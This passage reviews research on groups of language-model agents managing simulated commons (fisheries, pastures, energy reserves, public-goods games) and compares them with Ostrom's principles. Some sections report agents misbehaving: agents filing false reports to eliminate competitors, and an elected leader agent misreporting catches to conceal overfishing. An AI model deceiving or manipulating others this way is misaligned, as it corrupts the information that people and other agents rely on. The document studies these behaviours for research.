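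Mixed groups provide better evidence that talk matters, because a change in behavior can be traced to a conversation. Groups made up only of GPT-4o-mini agents, which run a smaller version of GPT-4o, always failed the standard fishery. Each agent took 20 tons in the first month, which emptied the lake. When Curvo and colleagues placed one GPT-4o-mini agent with four running DeepSeek-V3, it reduced its catch after the first discussion, and these groups survived the full year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three survived, and with three, the lake collapsed in the first month. When the other four agents ran GPT-4-turbo instead, groups with a single GPT-4o-mini agent collapsed after fewer than four months on average.

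In one of these conversations, the agents agreed in good faith to a limit that was too high. In the first month, the GPT-4o-mini agent, Luke, had caught 20 tons and the other four had caught 10 each. The others asked Luke to explain, and everyone accepted a limit of 10 tons each, reasoning that this would leave 50 tons, which would double back to 100. But after the first month's catch of 60 tons, the stock recovered only to 80, so the sustainable catch was now 8 tons each. The next month four agents took 10 tons and one took 6, and the stock fell to 68.

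The surviving groups lasted because the stronger agents cut their own catches when the stock required it. Ostrom's second principle calls for rules that fit local conditions, but a fixed limit of 10 tons is suitable only when the lake is full.

Restraint can also come from the agents' instructions rather than anything they work out together. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen and colleagues told each agent how much the agents liked, trusted or influenced one another. In groups of three, entirely positive relations gave clearly better results than entirely negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. But compared with instructions that didn't mention relationships, positive statements helped some models and hurt others, while GPT-4.1 groups of five hardly changed. A friendly group of agents may therefore be following its prompt, so it is worth checking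 for this before concluding that the group developed its own norm.

### Three herders on a pasture

Thomas Tuoti designed *MASTOC-LLM* (2026) to test whether agents develop Ostrom's institutions without prompting. The test covers mutual monitoring, graduated sanctions and gradual revision of rules. The model adapts an older simulation of the tragedy of the commons, replacing that version's fixed behavioral rules with decisions by language models. It is available from CoMSES Net, an online library of computational models.

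Three agents keep cows on a shared grassland. In each round, an agent receives a description of the grass, its own herd and what the other herders have been doing. The experimenter can also supply a memory of recent rounds and messages from the neighbors. The agent then adds one cow, removes one or leaves the herd alone, and explains its decision. If communication is on, it also sends a short message. The agents can run different models.

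These small steps make the game quite different from GovSim. Nobody can ruin the pasture in the first round, so the herders should have more time to notice a problem and discuss it. But they also cannot correct a serious mistake quickly. If there are nine cows too many, the three agents need at least three rounds to remove them, even if all of them cooperate. They cannot fine anyone, so they could sanction each other only with words or by adding more cows in retaliation.

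Preliminary experiments with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek R1:32b produced four recurring kinds of collapse, which Tuoti calls Cooperative Paralysis, Defection Cascade, Overshoot-Panic and Hybrid Architecture Failure. When a collapse begins depends on how much the agents remember, whether they can communicate, and how developers trained the model to behave after pretraining.

The published description names the four patterns without defining them and doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't tell how common each pattern is or whether more memory delays or hastens collapse. It also reports no case of the herders developing the institutions Tuoti was looking for. That is an early reason not to assume that newer models will develop them, but it is not yet much evidence that they can't.

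### Overuse that patience could have prevented

A group can also fail when success would serve each member's own interests. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied four agents that produce surplus electricity by day and run short at night. Each is told to keep its own electricity service running, and can store energy privately, give some to a shared reserve, use less, or request energy from the reserve. The agents cannot talk, trade or see what the others give and take, so they have even fewer ways to coordinate than agents in GovSim.

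The reserve replenishes according to a logistic rule, a standard model of a renewable stock. If *S* is the amount in the reserve, *K* its capacity and *r* the rate of regeneration, then

replenishment = *r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/*K*).

The reserve replenishes most when it is half full. Below that level, each withdrawal also reduces replenishment, so a group can fall into a decline that gets harder to reverse.

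The researchers varied *r* to make energy plentiful or scarce, and tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 in separate groups of four. All three models preserved the reserve when demand stayed within its maximum replenishment and overused it when demand was higher. In the harshest condition, demand was 20 percent above that maximum and requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 21 percent above it, so the agents asked for about as much as they needed and showed little restraint. The reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7. Later the agents needed more backup electricity, and the reserve lost some of its capacity.

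To find out whether this was avoidable, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two alternatives under the same conditions. In one, a planner maximizes the value of electricity service to the whole group. In the other, each user maximizes the value of its own service. Both calculations count each round 95 percent as much as the one before, and the reserve lasts in both. Selfish users could therefore have sustained it if they had been patient enough. The agents' behavior looked more like that of selfish users who give the future less weight.

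Individual self-interest, properly calculated, favors preserving the resource here, so this is not Hardin's tragedy in its usual form. The groups behaved like impatient users, but this does not prove that the models literally discount the future. The experiment also does not show that talk would have helped, since no group could talk. It does show that a model can follow its instructions sensibly from one round to the next while a group of its copies makes those instructions harder to fulfil.

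### When an agreement becomes an institution

Everyone in a GovSim group knows the agreed catch limit, but Ostrom's standard for a rule requires more than that. Whether the limit is an institution depends on who checks it, what happens when someone exceeds it, and whether it survives a change of members.

In the standard game, a scripted character called the Mayor announces each agent's catch by name before the discussion begins. Agents comment on large catches, but because the program does the monitoring, they never face the usual temptation to leave it to others. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the conversation from GovSim but still shows every agent what the others caught in earlier rounds. Researchers could test whether agents organize any monitoring themselves by using GovSim's setting that turns off the Mayor's report.

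Agents mostly respond to breaches with polite conversation. Luke's 20-ton catch brought a request for an explanation and a promise to do better. Curvo and colleagues describe a more elaborate case from a version of the game in which housemates must remove trash before it makes the house unlivable. Five DeepSeek-V3 agents had agreed that each would take out at least 15 units a month, and all five fell short. Without penalizing anyone, they lowered the minimum to 12, agreed to take turns taking out an extra 5 units each month, and promised to review the arrangement at their next meeting.

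The agents revised a rule they had made themselves, which resembles Ostrom's principle of collective choice. It is much less convincing as an example of enforcement. The villagers of Hirano also had some sympathy for people who broke a badly timed rule, but they still collected a fine. In the trash game, groups only sometimes followed the rotations they discussed.

Piatti and colleagues tested how a new member affects a group. Four GPT-4o agents played for three months, and then a newcomer joined with no knowledge of their history and instructions to make money without caring whether any fish remained. The share of runs that survived the year fell from 53 to 33 percent. Every fishery group lasted the full 12 months, while every pasture and river group collapsed. In one fishery conversation, the newcomer offered to work out a more balanced plan after the others objected to its catch of 40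 tons.

It is impressive that persuasion worked without a penalty, but two things helped the residents. For this experiment only, their instructions described them as locals who cared about their village and its people. All the founders were also still present and could explain the limit to the newcomer. A harder test would replace the agents one by one until none of those who made the original agreement remained, as has happened many times in Törbel since 1517.

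## Experiments in which agents can monitor and punish

Talking sometimes restrained a greedy newcomer in the GovSim fishery, but the villages Ostrom studied did not rely on persuasion alone. Several research teams have since given agents ways to fine one another, reward one another or take one another's resources. Some groups cooperated while rarely using their power to fine, and others fined the wrong members. The most promising result so far comes from a penalty that returns the fish to the lake.

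### Who pays for punishment?

A fine that reforms an offender benefits the whole group, but often only the punisher pays for it. This gives agents a reason to leave punishment to others, which is called second-order free-riding. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a game whose payoffs show how this problem arises.

The payoffs are the same as in the human experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Each of seven agents has 20 tokens it can put into a common project, which multiplies the total by 1.6 and splits it equally among them. Each agent also has another 20 tokens to keep or spend on punishing or rewarding the others. Each token spent either takes 3 tokens from another agent or gives it 1.

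Suppose that six agents contribute everything and the seventh contributes nothing:

| Situation | Each contributor earns | The free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| All seven contribute everything | 52 | n/a |
| One contributes nothing and nobody punishes | 47.4 | 67.4 |
| All six contributors spend one token on punishment | 46.4 | 49.4 |
| Five spend one token and the sixth spends none | 46.4 (the sixth earns 47.4) | 52.4 |

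The free-rider earns 15.4 tokens more than it would by contributing. Five punishment tokens take away only 15, so the group needs six to make free-riding unprofitable. If one of the six contributors keeps its punishment token, it finishes the round ahead of the other five, and the free-rider is still 0.4 tokens better off than if it had contributed.

If the punishment works and the free-rider contributes 20 tokens in the next round, every other member earns an extra 4.6 tokens, whether or not it helped to punish. Paying to punish can therefore be profitable, but an agent gains more if others pay instead. An agent that paid all six tokens alone would need the free-rider to contribute 20 tokens in each of two rounds to recover the cost.

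A reward moves one token from one member to another, so the group's total doesn't change. When a member spends one token on punishment, the target loses three, so the group loses four.

### Agents that chose whether to accept sanctions

As in the human version, each agent chose before every round between a group with punishments and rewards and a group with neither, so the agents could opt into a system of sanctions but did not design it. The experiment had seven players and 15 rounds, compared with 12 players and 30 rounds in the human version. The agents could not talk to each other, and their instructions did not tell them to cooperate or to maximize their earnings.

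| Model | Tokens contributed, out of 20 | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Tokens earned per round | Earnings if nobody had punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 47.5 |
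| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 45.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 43.2 |

The last column uses the same formula as for the human players, 40 + 0.6*c*. Most models played five runs, but o1-preview and o3-mini on high effort played one each because of their cost. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

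Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues identified four patterns. Llama, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini agents became more cooperative over time. o1-mini agents left the sanctioning group, and their contributions fell toward zero. o3-mini agents on low or medium effort kept contributing roughly the same amount whatever happened, while o1-preview agents and o3-mini agents on high effort alternated between cooperation and defection.

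Agents that joined the sanctioning group did not always contribute much. Agents running o3-mini on medium effort always joined it and contributed about 11 tokens, while GPT-4o-mini agents stayed out 41 percent of the time and contributed about 15.

The human players punished 1.66 times for every reward, but every model rewarded more often than it punished. A sample record shows an agent punishing a member who gave only 5 tokens and rewarding the highest contributor. GPT-4o agents earned the most because they punished so rarely, although Llama agents contributed 5 more tokens per round. In the single run with o3-mini on high effort, the agents earned less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Ostrom's laboratory groups that could fine each other but not talk also ended up worse off than groups that could do neither.

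The threat of punishment does not seem to explain much of the Llama agents' high contributions. In a robustness test, they still contributed 18.8 tokens when the researchers cut the effect of a punishment token from 3 tokens to 1, and 18.5 when punishing cost three times as much. However, these were single runs, and no run removed the sanctioning group altogether.

The agents may have been reluctant to punish because they wanted to avoid retaliation. GPT-4o classified their written explanations, and among the increasingly cooperative models, 31 percent of explanations about punishments and rewards mentioned avoiding retaliation. Retaliating against a particular agent would have been difficult, though, because the program relabeled the agents every round.

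The paper's title attributes the selfish behavior to reasoning, since the models trained to reason before answering contributed less. That difference may not hold for newer models. *CoopEval*, a later benchmark of social dilemmas, found that recent models consistently defect in single-round games, with or without reasoning turned on. Agents cannot build trust or respond to a defector in a single round, so this result does not show how the same models would behave over 15 rounds.

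### Punishment that did not increase contributions

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) includes groups with and without punishment. Four agents play together for 10 rounds and receive 20 tokens per round. Each token put in the common pot returns 0.4 tokens to every agent. In the punishment version, agents see what the others contributed and can assign each of them up to 10 punishment points. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

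People who played this game gave about 12 tokens more in the final round when they could punish. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and found a small decrease at every size. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network:

| Player | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed |
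|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | +12.2 | n/a |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

Part of the contrast comes from how people and agents behave without punishment. People's contributions fall by 0.91 tokens a round, so by the end there is a large loss that punishment could have prevented. The agents' contributions stayed flat or rose, but they still had plenty of room to improve, since agents running the largest model ended at about half the human level.

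The last column partly explains why punishment did not help. A positive number means that agents who gave more received more punishment. The number was clearly positive at three of the six model sizes and close to zero at two others. Only the largest model's agents clearly tended to punish those who gave less. Some people also punish generous members, often in revenge for earlier fines, but revenge doesn't explain the agents' behavior. Receiving punishment in one round had almost no connection with punishing others in the next, and with the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, the pattern appeared in the first round, before anyone had been punished.

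Teo argues that the models do not learn from the game as it unfolds. In level-k theory, a level-0 player does not think strategically, and a player at each higher level responds to players one level below. Teo thinks a model retrieves a fixed level for a familiar type of game and sticks to it. Even a correctly targeted fine would have little effect on such a player.

The absence of a human-like gain is a more reliable result than the exact size of the decrease. Teo repeated the experiment with four of the models, calling the penalty a deduction, a fee, points or a punishment. Agents running the 14-billion model ended at 10.7 tokens with "punishment" and 5.9 with "points", a larger difference than adding punishment had made. The 7-billion model's agents gave 16.0 tokens with "fees", slightly more than with no penalty. The program also counted unreadable answers as zero punishment, so agents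 may have tried to punish more often than was recorded.

Neither experiment let the agents talk to each other. In the human studies, talking helped more consistently than fines, so a fair test of enforcement among agents would need to allow both.

### How large does a penalty have to be?

Penalties themselves are hard to study when agents won't punish, or punish the wrong members. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, avoided this problem by writing a strategy into each agent's prompt. The scenario is the diner's dilemma, in which people who have agreed to split a restaurant bill each choose a cheap or an expensive meal. Ordering the expensive meal counts as defecting because the others help pay for it.

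The agents followed four strategies, which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had used in a mathematical model in 1992:

- A reluctant cooperator defects until someone punishes it, and then cooperates for good.
- An easygoing cooperator always cooperates but never punishes, so it is a second-order free-rider.
- A cooperator-punisher cooperates and punishes defectors.
- A moralist also punishes agents that fail to punish.

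Moralists directly address second-order free-riding by punishing agents who leave enforcement to others. This extra punishment still leaves the punisher worse off, so moralists also punish anyone who fails to punish a non-punisher.

Eight agents, all running Llama-3-70B, ate in two groups of four. After each meal, an agent compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and sometimes copied the other's strategy. If agent A's payoff is π(A) and agent B's is π(B), the probability that A copies B is

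1 / (1 + e^(π(A) − π(B))).

An agent that is 2 points behind copies the other 88 percent of the time, and one with an equal payoff does so half the time. The researchers ran two starting populations for 10 meals each, with three versions of the penalty:

| Starting population | Model sets the penalty | Target loses 3, punisher pays 1 | Target loses 6, punisher pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 2 reluctant cooperators, 1 easygoing cooperator | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers coexist | Moralists take over |
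| 2 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 3 reluctant cooperators, 1 easygoing cooperator | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers coexist |

When the model chose the size of the penalties, reluctant cooperators spread, and in the first population they had replaced everyone else by the second meal. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues infer that these penalties were too low to cancel the benefit of defecting, but they do not report the amounts. Fixed penalties of 3 or 6 points reversed the result in both populations.

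We can conclude little from the difference between 3 and 6 points, because moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same once the defectors are gone, and chance then decides which strategy wins. Each cell in the table is also a single run, and at least half of the agents in each population began as punishers. The experiment therefore shows that punishers can persist when the penalty is large enough, but it does not show how a group with few punishers would acquire more.

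Small fines were enough in the lasting commons Ostrom studied, so it also doesn't follow that real communities need large ones. Agents in the diner's dilemma adopt whichever strategy has the higher payoff, so a small fine can't work as a reminder.

### Covenants and swords among agents

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's 1992 experiment compared talk, fines and the two together, which makes it a natural one to repeat with agents. Hugo Dante repeated it in *From Swords to Syntax* (2025) and in a George Mason University dissertation, *Behavior in Silico* (2025). The dissertation uses language-model agents to study cooperation, sanctions, specialization and learning in a common-pool environment.

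The accounts of what happened are hard to reconcile. In the dissertation's abstract, Dante reports reproducing the central results of the 1992 experiment. Ruan and Zhang (2026) report second-hand, in *AgentCity*, that groups of five agents reached 100 percent efficiency with both agreements and sanctions but failed when they could only communicate.

That failure would differ greatly from the human results, in which regular talk worked well even without fines. Dante may have treated the success of agreements with sanctions as the central result, or the dissertation may include later experiments that turned out differently. Until the two accounts are reconciled, the safest reading is that talk combined with sanctions worked for these agents, while the effect of talk alone is uncertain.

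### Returning the catch

*Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026) tests a penalty that helps restock a depleted lake, which a fine in tokens does not do. In a standard fishing game, adding one greedy outsider reduced the stock to zero within two or three rounds, and social pressure did not prevent the collapse. The researchers then let the agents vote to sanction a member. If a majority agreed, the program immediately returned that member's catch to the water.

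This improved outcomes by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight random seeds (p < 0.015). Ejecting the outsider and returning the catch after a delay were both less effective.

The arithmetic of the GovSim lake suggests why. Suppose that four residents catch 10 units each from a full lake and the outsider catches 40, leaving 20. The table assumes that a delayed return happens after the remaining fish have reproduced:

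| Response | Fish left to reproduce | Stock next month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 |
| Eject the outsider | 20 | 40 |
| Return the catch a month later | 20 | 80 |
| Return the catch at once | 60 | 100 |

Ejection prevents further offenses but does not repair the damage already done. Returning the fish late still loses the offspring they would have produced, and if the outsider had taken all 60 remaining units, the fishery would have collapsed before the penalty took effect.

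Restitution alone is a weak deterrent, because an outsider that only has to return its catch risks little by trying again. But if the group detects every offense in time, restitution can protect the lake even if the outsider's behavior doesn't change. Hirano's villagers confiscated the illegal harvest and also imposed a fine.

A vote may also reduce second-order free-riding. In the token games, each punisher pays to punish. The abstract of *Restitution Over Deterrence* mentions no charge for voting, and if there was none, no member could save anything by leaving enforcement to the others. However, the agents did not have to invent this arrangement, because the researchers offered them a vote and a penalty that the program carried out.

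Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. If the outsider ran on the same model as the residents, this could equally be because the outsider was easier to persuade or because the residents were better at persuading.

The results for talk were more encouraging in the earlier GovSim experiment with a newcomer. Every fishery group survived, but Piatti and colleagues measured an average efficiency of 68 percent with a newcomer, compared with 91 percent without one. The residents in this experiment also had a working agreement to defend before the newcomer arrived.

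### Free monitoring and flat penalties

Punishment depends on knowing who did what, and these experiments usually give agents that information automatically. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, Teo, and Warnakulasuriya and colleagues all gave agents accurate records of one another's choices, so agents did not have to gather the information themselves and could not hide a catch or a contribution. The experiments therefore test whether agents will give up resources to punish, but not whether they will give up resources to monitor.

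Charging for information would make the dilemma much harder. Suppose an agent in the seven-player game had to pay one token for each member's contribution it checked. Checking all six other members would cost six tokens, more than the 4.6 it could gain in the next round from reforming one free-rider. The agents could save tokens by taking turns, as young men did on the mountain patrols in Japan, but they would need a way to arrange this.

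Letting agents choose fines from 0 to 10 makes Ostrom's graduated sanctions possible, but the fines are graduated only if agents impose larger ones for more serious or repeated offenses. Researchers can test this by checking whether an agent's fifth offense brings a larger fine than an identical first one, and whether a serious offense brings a larger fine than a minor one when the offenders have the same record. The fines can count as graduated whether they follow a written schedule or the agents' own choices, because Ostrom cared about the rules people actually used.

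*From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives a formula for penalties that increase with repeated defection. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in years of jail, a player who defects serves an extra λ*k* years, where *k* reflects that player's record of defection and λ sets how quickly the penalty grows. With λ = 2, *k* values of 1, 2 and 3 add 2, 4 and 6 years. The value of *k* can also decline over time, so that old offenses gradually stop counting.

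By this standard, the token games and the diner's dilemma had little chance of producing penalties that grow with repetition:

| Study | Penalties available | Obstacle to punishing repeat offenders more |
|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Any number of punishment tokens the agent can afford | Agents get new labels every round |
| Teo | 0 to 10 points per member | The punishment prompt lists only the current round's contributions |
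| Warnakulasuriya and colleagues | Fixed at 3 or 6 points, or set by the model | A reluctant cooperator reforms permanently after one punishment |

Punishment did increase with the seriousness of the offence in Teo's experiment, where agents running the largest model gave a member about one more punishment point for every 4 fewer tokens it contributed. This is a weak form of graduation, although Teo warns that these targeting results changed considerably with the wording. Restitution also takes more from an agent with a larger catch, but its abstract gives no sign that the penalty increases for repeat offenders.

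One experiment makes penalties grow with repetition, though mainly to protect agents from false accusations. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report one another for breaking rules in three settings, including a fishery. When a single report was enough to remove an agent, some agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors. Ye and Steinhardt therefore designed a reliability score that falls more steeply with each false report.

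The fishery was an exception. Agents trained on harmful material unrelated to fishing mostly made accurate reports there, apparently because overfishing by others hurt them too. This resembles Ostrom's explanation of why self-interested farmers watch their neighbors. Agents instructed to win at all costs were much less honest.

Other experiments leave more of the enforcement to the agents. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) makes peer punishment optional, and Rehm lets agents write penalties into law. But agents who can make rules may still avoid sanctioning members of their own group. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that agents agreed on in discussion with rules developed by an outside optimization process. In a public goods game, the outside process arrived at a flat penalty, in which agents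 spend one token to punish anyone who gave less than 10 in the previous round.

One group of deliberating agents instead required everyone to contribute at least 1 percent of their wealth, and declared that any shortfall would be deducted automatically. The simulation had no way to deduct anything, so each agent read the rule and decided whether to follow it.

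## Experiments in which agents vote on norms or elect leaders

Researchers have added votes to simulated fisheries, with agents choosing either a rule in ordinary language or a leader who proposes one. In the basic fishery, an agreement exists only in each agent's own notes, whereas after a vote on a rule every member knows what the rule is, even if nothing forces anyone to follow it. Groups with a vote usually did better than groups without one, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from voting.

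### One round of the voting game

Gupta and colleagues built a fishery with ten villagers who must eat a fixed amount of fish every day. Each round has four steps:

1. Each agent chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1. The program calculates the catch, adds it to the agent's savings and subtracts what the agent eats.
2. Each agent may punish one other villager. The program takes a fixed amount from the target and charges the punisher a fee.
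3. Each agent looks at how hard the others fished and how much they have earned, then rewrites its own strategy. This step is called social learning, because agents can adopt what seems to have worked for others.
4. Each agent proposes a policy for the whole community in a sentence or two, and the agents vote on the proposals. They all see the winning text before they fish again.

The agents propose and vote without holding a conversation. This requires only two model calls per agent in each round, so it takes much less computation than a discussion in a large group.

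If *R* is the number of fish in the lake and *e* is an agent's effort, then

catch = α × *e* × *R*,

where α measures how efficient fishing is. If *R*⁺ fish remain after everyone has fished, the next round begins with

*R*(next) = *R*⁺ + *r* × *R*⁺ × (1 − *R*⁺/*K*).

*K* is the lake's capacity, 300 fish, and *r* is the growth rate, which is 0.6 in a rich environment and 0.2 in a harsh one.

This is the same logistic growth as in the shared energy reserve, so the stock recovers fastest when the lake is half full. With 150 fish left, a rich lake gains 45 fish, or 4.5 per villager, while a harsh lake gains 15, or 1.5 per villager. To keep the stock at that level, the group must take about 23 percent of the fish each round in a rich lake and 9 percent in a harsh one. If the group keeps taking more than 37.5 percent in a rich lake or 17 percent in a harsh one, the stock shrinks toward zero.

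Some GovSim groups agreed on a fixed 10-ton limit. A limit on effort instead restricts each agent to a share of the lake, so catches fall automatically when the stock does.

A run ends when the fish stock gets too low or when the first villager runs out of savings and starves, so a group can also fail by fishing too little.

The agents can see one another's effort and earnings, but their instructions do not include the equations. Gupta and colleagues left them out because real fishers rarely know exactly how today's catch will affect next year's, and because a language model that recognizes a standard game may repeat a solution from its training data. Hiding the equations only partly solves the second problem, since the prompt still describes villagers who share a lake and have a community policy, from which a model could easily recognize the tragedy of the commons.

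The voted norm is an institution the agents author themselves, since they write the policy, choose among the proposals and decide whether to obey. The researchers decided how the group makes rules, with every agent submitting one proposal and a vote each round picking one winner. They also set the penalty and gave each agent its first strategy. The agents cannot decide to vote less often or to require a larger majority.

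### Rich lakes, harsh lakes and different models

Gupta and colleagues started some agents with an altruistic strategy, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and others with a selfish one, such as "Take as much as you can before others do". They tested altruistic, selfish and mixed groups with seven models from 2025 or earlier, and ran each combination ten times in each environment, for up to 50 rounds.

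In the harsh environment, groups running Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o survived longer if they started out altruistic. Groups running smaller models overfished early and collapsed, whatever strategies they started with. The choice of model explained only about 6 percent of the variation in survival time.

It explained 28 percent in the rich environment, where DeepSeek-R1 groups outlasted all the others and often reached round 50. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups typically lasted about 30 rounds regardless of how they started. Smaller models often did better with selfish strategies, because altruistic villagers sometimes caught too little and starved.

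Examples of the policies that agents proposed in the rich environment show how their ideas about a suitable effort changed:

| Round | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 or lower |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.8 or lower |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.6 or lower |
| 50 | 0.6 to 0.65 | 0.6 or lower |

Both models started by recommending maximum effort for everyone, on the mistaken assumption that the lake could sustain it. DeepSeek-R1 agents had reduced the target to 0.6 by round 10, while GPT-4o agents took until round 30. (Gupta and colleagues describe GPT-4o's targets as essentially unchanged, which does not fit these examples.)

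By round 40, a DeepSeek-R1 agent was also proposing that villagers pay into a common pool according to their means. A later proposal added penalties and extra support for two villagers at risk of starving. The program had no common pool, so that part could not take effect. Penalties were possible, but the paper does not report how often language-model agents punished anyone, so it is unclear whether the voted policies were rules in Ostrom's sense, which requires that members expect others to act on violations.

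A preliminary test with agents that followed fixed mathematical rules provides better evidence about punishment. When the program disabled punishment after round 15, the stock declined faster. But those agents punished with preset probabilities, so the test cannot show what a language model would choose to do.

### What happened without the vote

To find out what kept groups alive, Gupta and colleagues removed social learning, voting or both, a method known as ablation. They used DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, with 180 runs of each version. The average survival times were:

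| | With voting | Without voting |
|---|---|---|
| With social learning | About 23 rounds (estimate) | 17.56 rounds |
| Without social learning | 27.1 rounds | 16.22 rounds |

The paper compares the reduced versions with an average of 20.98 rounds, which seems to be the average across all four versions rather than for the full system alone. The statistical tests cover 900 observations, which matches 180 runs of one version plus all 720 runs in the ablation. If 20.98 is the average across all four versions, the full system must have averaged about 23 rounds.

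On these figures, voting added about 11 rounds when agents could not learn from one another and 5 or 6 when they could. The evidence that social learning shortened the survival of voting groups is weaker. Survival times varied so much between runs that a gap of four rounds could be due to chance, and the paper does not test it directly. The paper argues that voting alone can beat the full system by comparing selfish groups that only voted, which averaged 38.21 rounds, with all groups that only voted, which averaged 27.1. This shows that voting suited selfish groups, but not that adding social learning would have made them do worse.

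Still, there is good reason to expect social learning to cause trouble. An agent's catch is proportional to its effort, so whoever fishes hardest catches the most in any round. If one villager fishes at 1.0 while the other nine keep to 0.6, that villager catches two-thirds more than each of the others, even as the lake empties. The damage comes later and affects everyone equally, so an agent that copies the highest earner will tend to overfish unless punishment has wiped out the difference in earnings. A voted policy gives agents a target that does not depend on who is currently richest.

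The same tendency can help a group that is fishing too little. This may be why social learning without a vote sometimes worked well in altruistic groups.

Punishment could also have contributed to the difference. The parameter list for the rule-following agents sets the penalty at 10 fish, more than twice what each villager can sustainably catch per round in a rich lake. If the language-model agents faced a similar penalty, one punishment could starve a poor villager and end the run. Removing social learning might then have helped by giving agents less information about whom to punish. The ablation did not remove punishment, so it cannot test this explanation. The same list sets the punisher's cost at zero, although the paper describes punishment as costly. With no cost, agents would have no reason to leave punishment to others.

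Voting alone worked less well for GPT-4o groups, which averaged 16.65 rounds, compared with 32.33 for the other two models. Agents can only vote for policies that one of them has proposed, and GPT-4o's proposals in the rich environment were slow to reach a sensible limit.

### Electing a leader

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had agents vote for a leader rather than a policy. Their simulation, AgentElect, adds elections to the GovSim fishery. When a group of eight holds elections, four agents are permanent candidates and the other four vote.

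Each candidate's prompt assigns it a social value orientation, a psychological measure of how much a person cares about other people's outcomes relative to their own. The measure is an angle. A person at 0 degrees cares only about their own gain, a person at 45 degrees cares equally about their own and others' gains, and a person at 90 degrees cares only about others' gains. A person with a negative angle wants others to do worse. AgentElect's candidates are altruistic (above 57 degrees), prosocial (22 to 57), individualistic (−12 to 22) or competitive (below −12).

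Every month, the candidates write agendas and the voters choose among them. The candidate with the most votes becomes leader, even without a majority. All eight agents then decide privately how much to catch. The leader sees the true catches, reports on them and opens a discussion.

A run lasts up to six months. The lake holds 100 tons, as in GovSim, but the remaining fish multiply by a random number between 1 and 3 instead of always doubling. If they double, each of the eight agents can take 6.25 tons from a full lake and still let it refill. If they multiply by 1.5, the limit is about 4.2 tons. The agents fish before this growth, so they can't be sure in advance that a quota is safe.

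The leader cannot enforce the agenda. In one discussion, an altruistic leader named Julia proposed a quota of 4.1 tons each. Jack, an individualist who had caught 20 tons the month before, asked for 6 tons. Several others supported Jack, and the group settled on 5.5 tons. In another run, the leader asked Jack to explain a catch of 10 tons. Jack answered that taking more was rational while the rules were loose, and that the group needed enforceable quotas with real consequences. Two other agents preferred to talk through any violations. Jack was right that the group lacked enforcement, but the agents had no way to create binding penalties.

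The leader's report isn't always reliable. In half the runs, the prompts allowed agents to conceal or manipulate information. One competitive leader listed catches totaling 144 tons from a lake that held 100, then announced that 56 tons remained, having doubled the stock before subtracting the catch. Voters can replace such a leader the next month only if any fish remain.

The researchers created the office, selected the candidates, assigned their values and set the election rules. In the agenda prompt, they requested principles of sustainable fishing, a plan for quotas and an approach to enforcement, so the agents did not have to think of quotas themselves. The agents decided what the agendas would contain, whom to elect and how much to catch. Voters could not run for the office, and the group could not abolish it.

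Faulkner and colleagues report that groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 percent more fish in total than leaderless groups and survived 128.6 percent longer. Compared with groups whose leader was fixed from the start, they caught 16.7 percent more and survived 35.5 percent longer. The results for individual conditions do not add up to the same figures, however. A simple average across all eight conditions gives elected groups 43 percent more fish and 58 percent longer survival than leaderless groups. That is still a substantial improvement, but it varies a great deal:

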